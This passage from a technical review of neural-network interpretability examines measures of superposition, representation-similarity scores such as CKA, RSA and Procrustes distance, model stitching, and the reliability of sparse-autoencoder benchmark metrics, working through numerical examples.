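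This result makes features per dimension, r/m, harder to use as a measure. The ratio rose with width while the network was still adding features and fell once it had them all, so it peaked near the transition. A narrow network that has dropped many features can therefore have the same ratio as a wide one that has dropped none. A study of toy networks should report r/n, the share of features represented, as well as r/m.

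Neither measure can be computed directly for a language model, because n and the feature vectors are unknown. Earlier work found that the error of open language models also falls inversely with width, as in the phase of full representation, but this evidence is indirect.

### Counting features in a trained network

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, replace the unknown features with the latents of a sparse autoencoder. They run the network on many inputs, record the activation vectors of a layer with N neurons and train an autoencoder on them. For each latent they add up its activations over all inputs and divide by the total for all latents. The resulting shares pᵢ sum to 1, like probabilities. The exponential of their entropy is the number of effective features,

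F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

and the measure of superposition is ψ = F/N. Effective rank applies the same formula to eigenvalues, but a layer has at most N of those, whereas a dictionary can have many more latents than the layer has neurons.

Suppose an autoencoder for the three-neuron layer has found all five concepts. If each latent accounts for a fifth of the total activation, F is 5 and ψ is 1.67. If the latent for French accounts for 80 per cent and the others for 5 per cent each, F is about 2.18 and ψ is 0.73. Bereska and colleagues interpret values above 1 as superposition, so the second result would indicate no superposition, even though the same five directions still overlap in three dimensions.

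They intend rare and weak latents to count for less, and treat F as the number of neurons needed to transmit the features without interference. But the toy model predicts that it is specifically rare features that will share dimensions, so a value below 1 is poor evidence that a layer has no superposition in the original sense.

The measure, ψ, was tested on 100 toy networks of varying sparsity, each with 20 features and 5 neurons. A reference value was calculated from each network's weights, where the overlaps are visible. ψ was computed without those weights, using autoencoders with 40 latents trained on the networks' activations. Its correlation with the reference was 0.94. The sum of squared lengths, applied to the autoencoders' weights, gave values between 0.1 and 0.7 when values between 1 and 4 were expected. The high correlation shows that ψ orders toy networks well, but not that it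 gets the number of features right.

Another test used two small programs, one for reversing a short sequence and one for sorting it, that researchers had compiled into network weights. Bereska and colleagues compressed the networks into fewer and fewer dimensions. For reversal, ψ rose from about 0.3 to 1, and further compression then ruined performance without raising ψ further. This makes sense if superposition requires rare features, since such programs use most of their features on every input.

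### Dropout and adversarial training

Dropout switches off random neurons during training, so that a network cannot rely on any single one. In networks trained on a small logic task, it lowered the number of effective features, a measure of superposition, by up to 50 per cent, and narrow networks lost the most. Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature spreads over several neurons as a backup, which leaves room for fewer features. Earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic. If the suggested explanation is right, a count of polysemantic neurons and a measure of superposition can move in opposite directions on the same network.

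Their main application concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggested that interference between features makes such attacks possible. If so, adversarial training, which trains a network on these inputs to make it robust, should reduce superposition.

The effect of adversarial training on the number of effective features varied with the task, the network's width and the layer. On simple image sets with two classes, it raised the number to as much as twice the baseline. With ten classes, it lowered the number by up to 60 per cent, especially in early layers. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden neurons lost effective features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a standard image network, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while late layers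 ended up with as many as four times the original number.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity add features for defence, while those without it reduce the number they use. Some results don't fit this pattern, such as cases where moderate adversarial training raised the feature count and stronger training lowered it below the baseline. But the increases are evidence against the prediction that robustness always comes with less superposition, provided the measure isn't biased between the networks being compared.

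### Dependence on the dictionary

That condition is hard to guarantee because F counts latents, and the number of latents in use depends on how researchers train the autoencoder. Bereska and colleagues varied the dictionary size from 32 to 1,024 latents for a network with 64 hidden neurons. With a sparsity penalty λ of 0.1 or 1, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept rising throughout, as the autoencoder split single features into several latents. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

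The plateau is encouraging, but it comes from a small artificial task with a known limit on the number of meaningful features. Nobody knows that limit for a language model. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, Bereska and colleagues used existing autoencoders with 32,768 latents for each layer of 512 outputs. In one layer, 21,000 latents were active at least once. The paper's text reports 5,600 effective features for that layer, or about 11 per output, but a figure caption reports 10,000, or about 20 per output, for what appears to be the same layer. Bereska and colleagues checked that the count settled as they added text, but they used only one dictionary size, so a larger dictionary might have given a different count.

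For this reason they recommend comparing networks measured with identical settings and not treating F as a literal count. Even with identical settings, the comparison may not be fair. If one network's activations are twice as large as another's, the same λ is effectively half as strong for it, because the reconstruction error grows with the square of the activations while the penalty grows in proportion to them. A weaker penalty can raise the count, as in the test with 64 neurons. Adversarial training or dropout could therefore change F just by changing the size of the activations, unless researchers rescale the activations before training the autoencoder.

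## How can the representations of two networks be compared?

A similarity measure takes the activation vectors that two networks produce for the same inputs and returns one number for how similar they are. A claim about an architecture should hold for nearly all of its training runs, even though they start from different random weights and end with different ones. Counts of dimensions or features alone cannot establish this, because two layers can both have a participation ratio of 10 but use those dimensions for different properties of the input.

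The order of a network's neurons is arbitrary, so subtracting one network's activations from another's doesn't work. The neuron that responds to French may be the third in one training run and the two-hundredth in another, and a further run may spread the response to French over many neurons. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) catalogues more than 30 measures for comparing representations, most of which account for these differences.

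### Comparing without matching neurons

Let X be the table of the first network's activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and let Y be the same for the second network. Researchers usually subtract each neuron's mean activation before comparing the tables.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where the same problem arises between two brains. In its original form, one computes the correlation between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs. This gives a similarity matrix S for the first network and S′ for the second, and the score is

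RSA = rank correlation between the entries of S and S′.

If both networks represent a cow and a horse as similar and a lorry as different, the matrices agree, whichever neurons are involved.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products in place of correlations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. The linear version is

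CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Apart from a constant that cancels, the numerator adds up the squared covariances between every neuron of one network and every neuron of the other. Multiplying the two matrices of inner products entry by entry and adding up the products gives the same number. CKA is 0 if no neuron in one network covaries with any neuron in the other, and 1 if the two clouds of points have the same shape.

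The orthogonal Procrustes distance compares the clouds directly. It uses the rotation Q, with reflections allowed, that brings one cloud as close as possible to the other:

d² = min ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*.

The last term, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the matrix's singular values. If researchers first scale X and Y to length 1, d² ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for unrelated clouds.

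*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) extended this to a family of distances that differ in the transformations they allow. The strictest one allows only reordering the neurons, so each neuron must have a counterpart in the other network.

An older method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), searches for the weighted sum of neurons in each network that correlates best with one in the other. It then repeats the search for further sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. The table shows which changes to one network leave each score as it was:

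| Measure | Reordering neurons | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Linear CKA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | changed |
| Procrustes, scaled to length 1 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | changed |
| RSA with correlations | unchanged | changed | unchanged | changed |
| Reordering-only distance, unscaled | unchanged | changed | changed | changed |

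CCA is invariant to invertible linear maps, and one argument for this is that the next layer of a network could undo any such map. However, Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure with this invariance cannot distinguish between full-rank representations when there are at least as many neurons as inputs. With 500 inputs and 1,000 neurons, for example, a linear map can turn almost any arrangement of the points into any other. They therefore argued for invariance to rotation and uniform scaling only. In their tests, CKA matched the corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starts, and CCA did not.

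CKA is invariant to rotation, so it cannot test any claim about single neurons. For example, the three-neuron layer from the background section and its rotated version have a CKA of exactly 1. The distance that allows only reordering of neurons can detect the difference between them.

RSA in its original form also changes under rotation, for a less useful reason. Correlation subtracts each vector's average over the neurons, and that average depends on the axes. The rotation changes the correlation between the activation vectors for French and code from −0.5 to 0, although the angle between them stays at 90 degrees. Shifting the whole cloud generally changes this version of RSA too, unless every neuron shifts by the same amount, although Klabunde and colleagues list it as unaffected by such shifts. RSA with Euclidean distances avoids both problems, so a study that reports RSA should state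 which measure it used to fill in the matrices.

Shape metrics also obey the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two networks is never greater than the length of a route through a third. This matters when researchers compare many networks, because clustering methods can go wrong with distances that violate the inequality. Using 1 − CKA as a distance can violate it. Suppose network A represents only colour, C only shape, and B both equally strongly. CKA is 0.71 between A and B, 0.71 between B and C, and 0 between A and C. A and C are then 1 apart, but the route through B is only 0.59 long. The angle whose cosine is CKA does satisfy the inequality in this example, because the angles are 45, 45 and 90 degrees.

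### High scores for unrelated layers

Suppose two layers share one direction with a variance of 100, and each has 100 further directions with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to anything in the other layer. With plenty of inputs,

CKA = 100² / (100² + 100 × 1²) = 10,000 / 10,100 ≈ 0.99.

The two layers share one of their 101 directions, and half of the variance in each layer is unrelated to the other. CKA is still high because it uses squared variances, which give the shared direction 10,000 times the weight of any other. The mean canonical correlation is 1/101, or about 0.01, because CCA weights all directions equally. The squared Procrustes distance is 1, halfway along its scale, because the shared direction accounts for half the variance.

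All three results are correct. If the shared direction tracks text length, a CKA of 0.99 means that both networks represent length strongly, but they may have nothing else in common.

Small samples also inflate CKA, because of the same self-pairs that deflate the participation ratio. For two unrelated layers, each with p neurons that vary equally and independently, the expected CKA from n inputs is about p/(p + n). With 1,000 neurons per layer, that is about 0.5 for 1,000 inputs and 0.09 for 10,000.

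Klabunde and colleagues point to a corrected estimator, which matters most when there are fewer inputs than neurons but also matters for calculations in batches. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) proposed averaging over small batches because storing a wide network's activations for a whole dataset takes too much memory. In the example, batches of 100 inputs would give unrelated layers a score of about 0.91 without the correction.

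### Tests against behaviour

The measures often disagree, so researchers need an outside standard to choose between them. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) uses the networks' behaviour as that standard. A good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, but not to other changes.

The first comparison used copies of BERT, an early language model, trained from different random starts. The variant of CCA used gives more weight to the directions that matter most in the original activations. By this measure, layer 7 of one network was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network, so the random start affected the measured distance more than large differences in depth did. CKA did better, and distinguished layer 7 of the other network from layers 4 and 10 of the same one.

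The result was the opposite when they deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical distance between two networks trained from different random starts. CKA did not reach this threshold until 97 per cent of the directions were gone. By then, a linear probe that classified sentences as positive or negative had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. The Procrustes distance crossed the threshold at about 85 per cent of directions deleted, when the probe's accuracy was 70 per cent, and weighted CCA crossed it at about 55 per cent, when accuracy was 75 per cent. As in the worked example, the deleted directions carried little variance but much of the information about sentiment.

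Ding and colleagues then computed the rank correlation between each measure and the difference in behaviour for larger collections of networks:

| What varied | Behaviour compared | Procrustes | CKA | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer | sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Random start and deleted directions | sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Random seed of final training | sentences that defeat a common shortcut | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
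| Random seeds of both training stages | sentences with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Random seeds of both training stages | sentences with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes is a sensible default because it performed close to the best measure in each of the first three tests. No measure was much use in the last two. The measures did no better in an image test, where the correlations were 0.060 for Procrustes and 0.041 for CKA.

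The third test is the most relevant to claims about architectures. It used 100 copies of one pretrained network, whose final training differed only in the random seed. All did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the difficult ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. Some differences between seeds therefore reflected real differences in what the networks had learned, and a good measure should detect at least some of them.

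### Different scores for the same function

CKA can also change when a network's behaviour barely does. In *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) found cases in which they could manipulate CKA heavily with little effect on what the network did. According to Klabunde and colleagues, researchers have even made it match values they had chosen in advance.

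Changing a layer can lower its CKA with the original without affecting the network's outputs. For example, a layer has ten directions of variance 1, and a copy of it has one extra neuron that varies independently of the rest with variance 10. If the extra neuron's outgoing weights are zero, the network's outputs stay the same, but the copy's CKA with the original is √(10/110), or about 0.30. The score depends on the variance chosen for the extra neuron, and a variance of 3 would give about 0.73.

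The same trick can also raise CKA. Two unrelated layers, each with ten such directions, have a CKA of 0. If both gain an unused neuron that tracks image brightness with variance 10, their CKA rises to 100/110, or 0.91.

Such neurons are contrived, but Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, showed that ordinary training can produce a similar problem. Their simplest example is a layer of four ReLU neurons that represents a compass direction. Each neuron responds most to one direction, and these preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart. The four directions could be north, east, south and west, or the points halfway between them. A linear readout can recover every compass direction perfectly from either set of neurons.

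The similarity matrices nevertheless differ. With the first set, the inputs north and east each activate a different neuron, so their inner product is 0. With the second, each input activates two neurons at a strength of 0.71, and one neuron is common to both, so the inner product is 0.5. With the four main compass points as inputs, the CKA between these equivalent layers is 0.82. CKA's invariance to rotation doesn't apply here, because turning the preferred directions does not rotate activation space.

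Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth tested whether this happens in trained networks by training 1,000 small autoencoders (networks that reproduce their input) on rotated copies of one handwritten character. The hidden neurons came to respond most strongly to particular angles, and the offset of these angles varied from run to run. In networks with 15 active neurons, CKA between runs fell as the difference in offset grew, with a correlation of −0.91. The offset had no clear relation to the reconstruction error (a correlation of 0.03).

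The effect is smaller when many neurons with broad responses cover the same range. In the compass example, the inner product can vary by 0.5 with 4 neurons, but by only about 0.025 with 16 neurons after normalisation. Training can undo this benefit. In some runs, training noise or a penalty on activity reduced a layer of 15 neurons to four effective directions. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth call the effect a confound but not necessarily a fault, because a researcher may want to know whether one neuron or two respond to north. The equivalence holds only for tasks that treat all angles alike. They also found that CKA changes with image rotation in standard pretrained vision models, but did not show that the differing representations were functionally equivalent in those models.

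### Model stitching

Model stitching compares representations by behaviour, by testing directly whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers freeze the early layers of one network and the late layers of a second, then train a simple layer to connect them. If the combined network performs as well as the second network alone, they count the two representations as compatible. The connecting layer is usually an affine map (a linear map plus a constant), so that it cannot learn much of the task by itself.

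Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, tested how far such compatibility can mislead. They trained a front network on CIFAR-10 photographs to which they had added a coloured pixel that indicated the class. This network learned to rely on the pixel and did little better than chance on unmodified photographs. They stitched it into an ordinary network, which recognised the objects themselves. Standard stitching rated the two networks as highly similar in their deep layers. This is probably because the deep layers of both have already sorted the images into ten groups, so the connecting layer only has to match the groups.

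To fix this, they made an artificial image for each training photograph by adjusting random noise until it produced almost the same activations in the front network at the stitch. They trained the connecting layer on these artificial images, using the end network's own responses to them as the target, and tested it on ordinary photographs. If the two networks rely on different cues, the end network responds differently to the artificial image and the photograph, and the connection fails. With this method, the similarity between the pixel network and the ordinary one quickly fell to chance level.

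The method also revealed differences between adversarially trained (robust) networks and ordinary ones, which had appeared functionally similar under standard stitching. Pairs of robust networks were more alike than any other pairing.

Athanasiadis and colleagues also compared stitching with CKA. Recomputing CKA on the artificial images also exposed differences that standard CKA missed, but the results could still differ considerably from those of the new stitching method. They consider stitching easier to interpret because its score is the agreement between two sets of predictions, whereas a CKA of 0.7 has no such meaning. All their experiments used image classifiers, and there is no known correct answer for how similar two networks are. One variant also failed a basic check, because it did not recover a perfect match when they stitched a large vision transformer to itself.

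### Training for similarity

A further question is whether training a network for higher CKA brings closer agreement on new data. In *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026) trained a network to recognise, from electrical recordings of the brain, which of five movements a person was imagining. To get the network to represent the movements in the same way for different people, they added a term to the training objective that rewarded high CKA between people. The comparison is between people within one network, but the measures are the same.

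CKA within the training batches rose by about 0.04, but agreement did not improve on data from people left out of the training. Notaro and colleagues measured this agreement by RSA, and the average fell from 0.153 without the extra term to 0.135 at its strongest setting. The fall means little, because each setting had only three seeds, and agreement without the extra term had a standard deviation of 0.085 across those seeds. The experiment also covered just one architecture and 19 people.

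They also computed a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest agreement possible given the noise in each person's similarity matrix. They calculated it as the average correlation between each person's matrix and the mean of everyone else's. The ceiling fell from 0.326 to 0.252, so the gap between agreement and ceiling shrank from 0.173 to 0.116, which on its own would wrongly suggest that training had worked.

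In a simulation where the true agreement between artificial groups was 0.30, a flexible alignment method produced the opposite error, raising the measured agreement from 0.461 to 0.837. The ceiling also rose, and the gap shrank even though the estimate had moved further from the true value. Notaro and colleagues therefore recommend reporting agreement, ceiling and gap together.

### What a controlled comparison can show

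Most of these failures come from treating a single score as an absolute measure of similarity. Comparing scores is more dependable if the inputs stay fixed. For example, Kornblith and colleagues found that a layer matched its counterpart in another run better than it matched other layers, which they could establish without knowing what a CKA of 0.7 means. The sampling bias also matters less when every comparison uses the same number of inputs and layers of similar width and dimension.

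A comparison of two architectures can use the agreement between runs of the same architecture as its ceiling. Suppose networks of different architectures have an average CKA of 0.80. If runs within each architecture also average 0.80, the score is no evidence that the architecture matters. If they average 0.95, the gap is some evidence that it does, provided it is large compared with the variation between seeds. Five runs of each architecture give 10 pairs within each and 25 between them, but these pairs are not independent because they share networks. Ding and colleagues warn that significance tests which assume independence are invalid for networks that share a pretraining seed, and the same caution applies here.

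Using several measures guards against the dominance of a few large directions. In the example with 101 directions, a study that reported only CKA would have missed the disagreement with Procrustes and CCA, which reveals that the overlap lies in a single large direction. A measure of behaviour should accompany these measures. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ in some layer, unless the final classifier accounts for the whole difference. However, networks with different representations can still behave the same, as the compass example shows. Finding out which features two runs share requires comparing the features themselves, for instance between dictionaries trained from different seeds.

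## How are the features found by sparse autoencoders scored?

Since a language model's true features are unknown, researchers score sparse autoencoders indirectly. The oldest scores measure how well an autoencoder reconstructs activation vectors and how few latents it uses to do so.

### Reconstruction and sparsity

The L0 of an autoencoder is the average number of latents active per token (a word or piece of a word). Explained variance measures the reconstruction:

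explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (total variance of h).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an autoencoder that always outputs the average activation vector scores 0. Directions with high variance dominate the score. In the earlier layer with eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1, an autoencoder that reconstructed only the main direction would score 0.8, although it would miss everything the network represents in the other two directions.

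Reconstruction and sparsity scores mean little on their own. Principal component analysis, which uses the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix as latents, reconstructs every vector perfectly, but nearly all of its latents are active on every token. Researchers therefore compare autoencoders at a similar L0, the average number of latents active per token.

Loss recovered measures whether the rest of the network can work with the reconstruction. Researchers replace the layer's activations with the autoencoder's output and record the network's loss, which is lower the more probability it gives to the correct next token. They compare this with the original loss and with the loss after setting the layer to zero:

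loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss).

Suppose the loss is 3.0 originally, 12.0 when the layer is replaced with zeros and 3.3 when it is replaced with the reconstruction. The score is (12.0 − 3.3)/(12.0 − 3.0), or 97 per cent, even though the reconstruction makes the network noticeably worse. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rises from about 20 to 27, or by 35 per cent. A perplexity of 20 means that the network is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. The score is high because zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. If researchers used a milder replacement with a loss of 6.0, the same autoencoder would score only 90 per cent, although the reconstruction would still increase the loss by 0.3.

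A good reconstruction can also come from the wrong features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this in *SynthSAEBench*, using artificial activation vectors with known features. Matryoshka autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct the input from the first part of the dictionary alone as well as from the whole, recovered the true features best despite poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit autoencoders select latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left unexplained. They improved their reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between feature directions, without learning the features themselves.

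### The SAEBench suite

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) assembled eight metrics to measure more than reconstruction and applied them to over 200 autoencoders of seven designs. Five of the metrics test whether latents correspond to concepts.

Sparse probing starts from a labelled concept, such as whether a text is in French. It selects the k latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, and trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so a high score at k = 1 means a single latent predicts the concept well.

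Automated interpretation uses the test of written descriptions from the background section. A language model writes a description of a latent, and a language model then uses that description to predict whether the latent is active on each of 14 texts. The score is the share of correct predictions. Ten of the texts are random and will seldom activate the latent, so always predicting "inactive" would score about 71 per cent.

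RAVEL tests whether researchers can use the latents to change one fact about an entity without changing others. For example, they train a mask that selects which latent values to copy from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", so that the network places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The disentanglement score is the average of a "cause" score, for making the intended change, and an "isolation" score, for leaving the other facts unchanged.

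Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. Researchers set to zero the N latents that contribute most to detecting gender, and test the classifier on balanced data:

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − biased accuracy) / (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy).

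The unbiased accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If the three accuracies in the formula are 72, 60 and 90 per cent, the score is (72 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. Researchers zero the N latents that matter most for one class, then subtract the other classifiers' average drop in accuracy from the drop for that class's classifier. If the dentist classifier loses 30 percentage points and the others lose 4 on average, the result for dentists is 0.26. The final score is the average over the classes.

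Rankings by reconstruction predicted rankings on the other metrics poorly. At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka autoencoders scored lower than several other designs on loss recovered but highest on sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Larger dictionaries improved scores for loss recovered and automated interpretation but lowered SCR scores for most designs. Karvonen and colleagues advise against merging the metrics into a single score because any weighting would be arbitrary.

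### How noisy the scores are

Developers use such scores to choose between small changes in design, so the metrics must be able to detect small differences. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits the suite, which Chanin had helped to build. It also covers sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

The first test ran each evaluation five times on one published autoencoder with about 65,000 latents, trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. Only the random seed of the evaluation changed, so any difference between the five scores was noise in the metric. If s is their standard deviation, the minimum reliable difference between two autoencoders evaluated once each is

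2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

at 95 per cent confidence. The √2 reflects the noise in both scores. The factor 2.78 comes from the t-distribution and is larger than the familiar 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
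| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

A difference of 0.02 would be convincing on sae-probes but meaningless on SCR. TPP is least reliable at small N. With 10 latents, its mean was 0.025 and its standard deviation was 0.010, so the same formula gives a minimum reliable difference of 0.039, which is larger than the mean score.

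RAVEL's low noise is partly a result of averaging. Its disentanglement score is the average of two components, cause and isolation, which had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If their errors were independent, the score's standard deviation would be about 0.013, but it was 0.001. The errors must have nearly cancelled, probably because each run trains a new mask, and some masks change more facts than others, both targeted and untargeted, which raises cause and lowers isolation.

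Averaging several evaluations of each autoencoder lowers the threshold. The audit's formula gives about 2.3s for three evaluations each and 1.5s for five, higher than the rounded 1.6s and 1.0s in its text. The thresholds in the table are rules of thumb, because the noise differed by up to a factor of two between the four published autoencoders that Chanin tested.

They also leave out variation between training seeds. A gap above the threshold is evidence that two particular autoencoders differ, but retraining either one from another seed might reverse their order.

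### Scores during training

The second test followed autoencoders through training, on the assumption that scores on a good metric should improve as the autoencoders learn. Chanin trained four very different autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at 28 checkpoints. Two were Matryoshka autoencoders and two were BatchTopK autoencoders, which keep only the largest activations in each batch so that an average of k latents are active per token.

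When researchers zeroed 500 latents, SCR and TPP fell during training for all four autoencoders. TPP rose when they zeroed 10 latents or fewer and fell when they zeroed 50 or more. For both BatchTopK autoencoders, SCR fell even at its standard setting of 10 latents, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 and 0.05 over the whole run. Someone relying on SCR would have concluded that training was making these two autoencoders worse. Scores for sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretation and RAVEL's disentanglement all rose.

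A harder comparison used four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed only in the number of nested dictionaries sampled at each training step. Chanin trained each variant from three seeds and split the variation in every score into parts due to the variant, the training seed and changes between checkpoints. The variant's share exceeded 20 per cent for only 7 of 34 metrics, counting different settings of one test separately. By chance alone, a share that large would occur less than once in a thousand cases.

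Even a count of seven is generous. Four of the seven are basic statistics of the autoencoder: explained variance, mean squared error, the cosine between input and reconstruction, and the share of latents that are ever active. The first three measure nearly the same thing. The other metrics that passed were sae-probes with one latent (27 per cent), sae-probes with five latents (25 per cent) and RAVEL's disentanglement score (25 per cent). For RAVEL, the training seed accounted for another 26 per cent, and the average correlation between rankings from different seeds was only 0.20.

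The metrics that did separate the variants also disagreed about which was best. Explained variance ranked the variant with one nested dictionary first on all three seeds, while sae-probes with five latents ranked the one with two first. The top variant under SCR with 10 latents was different for each seed, which would happen 38 per cent of the time if each were picked at random from the four. Across all sufficiently stable metrics, the average pairwise rank correlation was 0.44 for the four very different autoencoders and 0.08 for the similar ones. The suite can therefore distinguish broad families of autoencoder, but it gives little guidance on the small changes that make up most development work.

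### Autoencoders with a known answer

Falling scores could in principle be correct, if longer training made an autoencoder worse at isolating concepts. Settling this requires autoencoders of known quality, which are possible only with artificial data.

SynthSAEBench provides such data, with 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions. To make each artificial activation vector, a program randomly chooses which features are present, gives each a strength and adds up their directions. On average, 34 features are active at once. Some features occur much more often than others, and two thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can appear only together with a more general one, such as "dog". The data satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore describe the benchmark as a minimum test, because an autoencoder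 that fails on it is very unlikely to work on a real language model.

Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on these data, using five designs at seven levels of L0. The dictionaries were deliberately too small, with only 4,096 latents each, because dictionaries for real models probably are too. Two scores measured the autoencoders' true quality. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature to maximize the average cosine between their directions, and reports that average. F1 measures whether a latent is active at the same times as its feature.

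Artificial versions of sparse probing tracked MCC fairly well. The rank correlation was between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that involved at least one of the 4,096 most frequent features, and between −0.41 and 0.23 for concepts built only from rarer features, which the autoencoders had no room to learn. A good metric should behave roughly this way, although the separation was weaker on artificial data in which features were active more often. The metric also has a ceiling, since almost every autoencoder exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on single features with 16 latents, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

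TPP's correlation with MCC was −0.03 with 10 latents and 0.60 with 500. With 500 latents, however, the correlation was 0.71 for the features that the autoencoders had no room for, so TPP was measuring something other than how well the autoencoders had learned the tested features.

SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.65 with 10 latents and −0.64 with 500, so at the larger setting better autoencoders tended to score lower. Chanin also built a perfect oracle, an artificial autoencoder that has 4,096 true features as its dictionary and uses their exact activations. Even with 10 latents, the oracle scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

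A possible reason is that SCR always removes the same number of latents. If one latent captures gender exactly, zeroing ten also removes nine others, some of which the classifier may need to recognise professions. An autoencoder that spreads gender over ten latents would lose less. This would also explain why the problem gets worse as N grows, though the audit did not test this explanation.

Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP, and the evidence against their usual settings is strong. SCR might still work with few latents, but its correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across three variants of the artificial data, each tested with only five trained autoencoders. Some of SAEBench's conclusions hold without the two metrics. For example, Matryoshka autoencoders also did best on sparse probing and RAVEL, and they recovered the known features best. The evidence that larger dictionaries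 isolate concepts less well is now weaker and comes mainly from a separate test for feature absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs.

Neither automated interpretation nor RAVEL could be tested artificially, because the first requires real text and the second requires a real language model. Both are repeatable, but the audit provides no evidence on whether they track true quality.

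### The best metric and its blind spot

Of the metrics that test for concepts, sae-probes did best. It had little noise, rose steadily during training and best separated the four very different autoencoders. The spread between their scores was 5 to 7 times the metric's noise from one checkpoint to the next, compared with 3 to 4 times for ordinary sparse probing and 1.8 times for automated interpretation. Chanin attributes this to the larger number of datasets, over which random sampling errors average out, and to cross-validation, which tunes the classifier's penalty on large weights for each dataset instead of fixing it in advance.

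However, sae-probes tests only the encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and not the decoder, which holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a published autoencoder so that every latent had the wrong direction. The score stayed at 0.881 because the classifiers use only the latents' activations. Ordinary sparse probing and automated interpretation did not detect the damage either, but RAVEL's disentanglement score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and the SCR and TPP scores fell to about zero.

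A high score on sae-probes is therefore evidence that the latents detect concepts, but not that adding a latent's direction to the network's activations can change its behaviour. To test the latter, researchers need a metric that uses the decoder. RAVEL is the most reliable such metric in the suite, although the suite's implementation works only for Gemma-2-2B.

### Agreement between seeds

All these metrics score one autoencoder at a time. If its latents are the network's real features, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations with a different random seed should find them too. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) gave encouraging early evidence when it compared two seeds and reported that its training runs were robust to the choice of seed.

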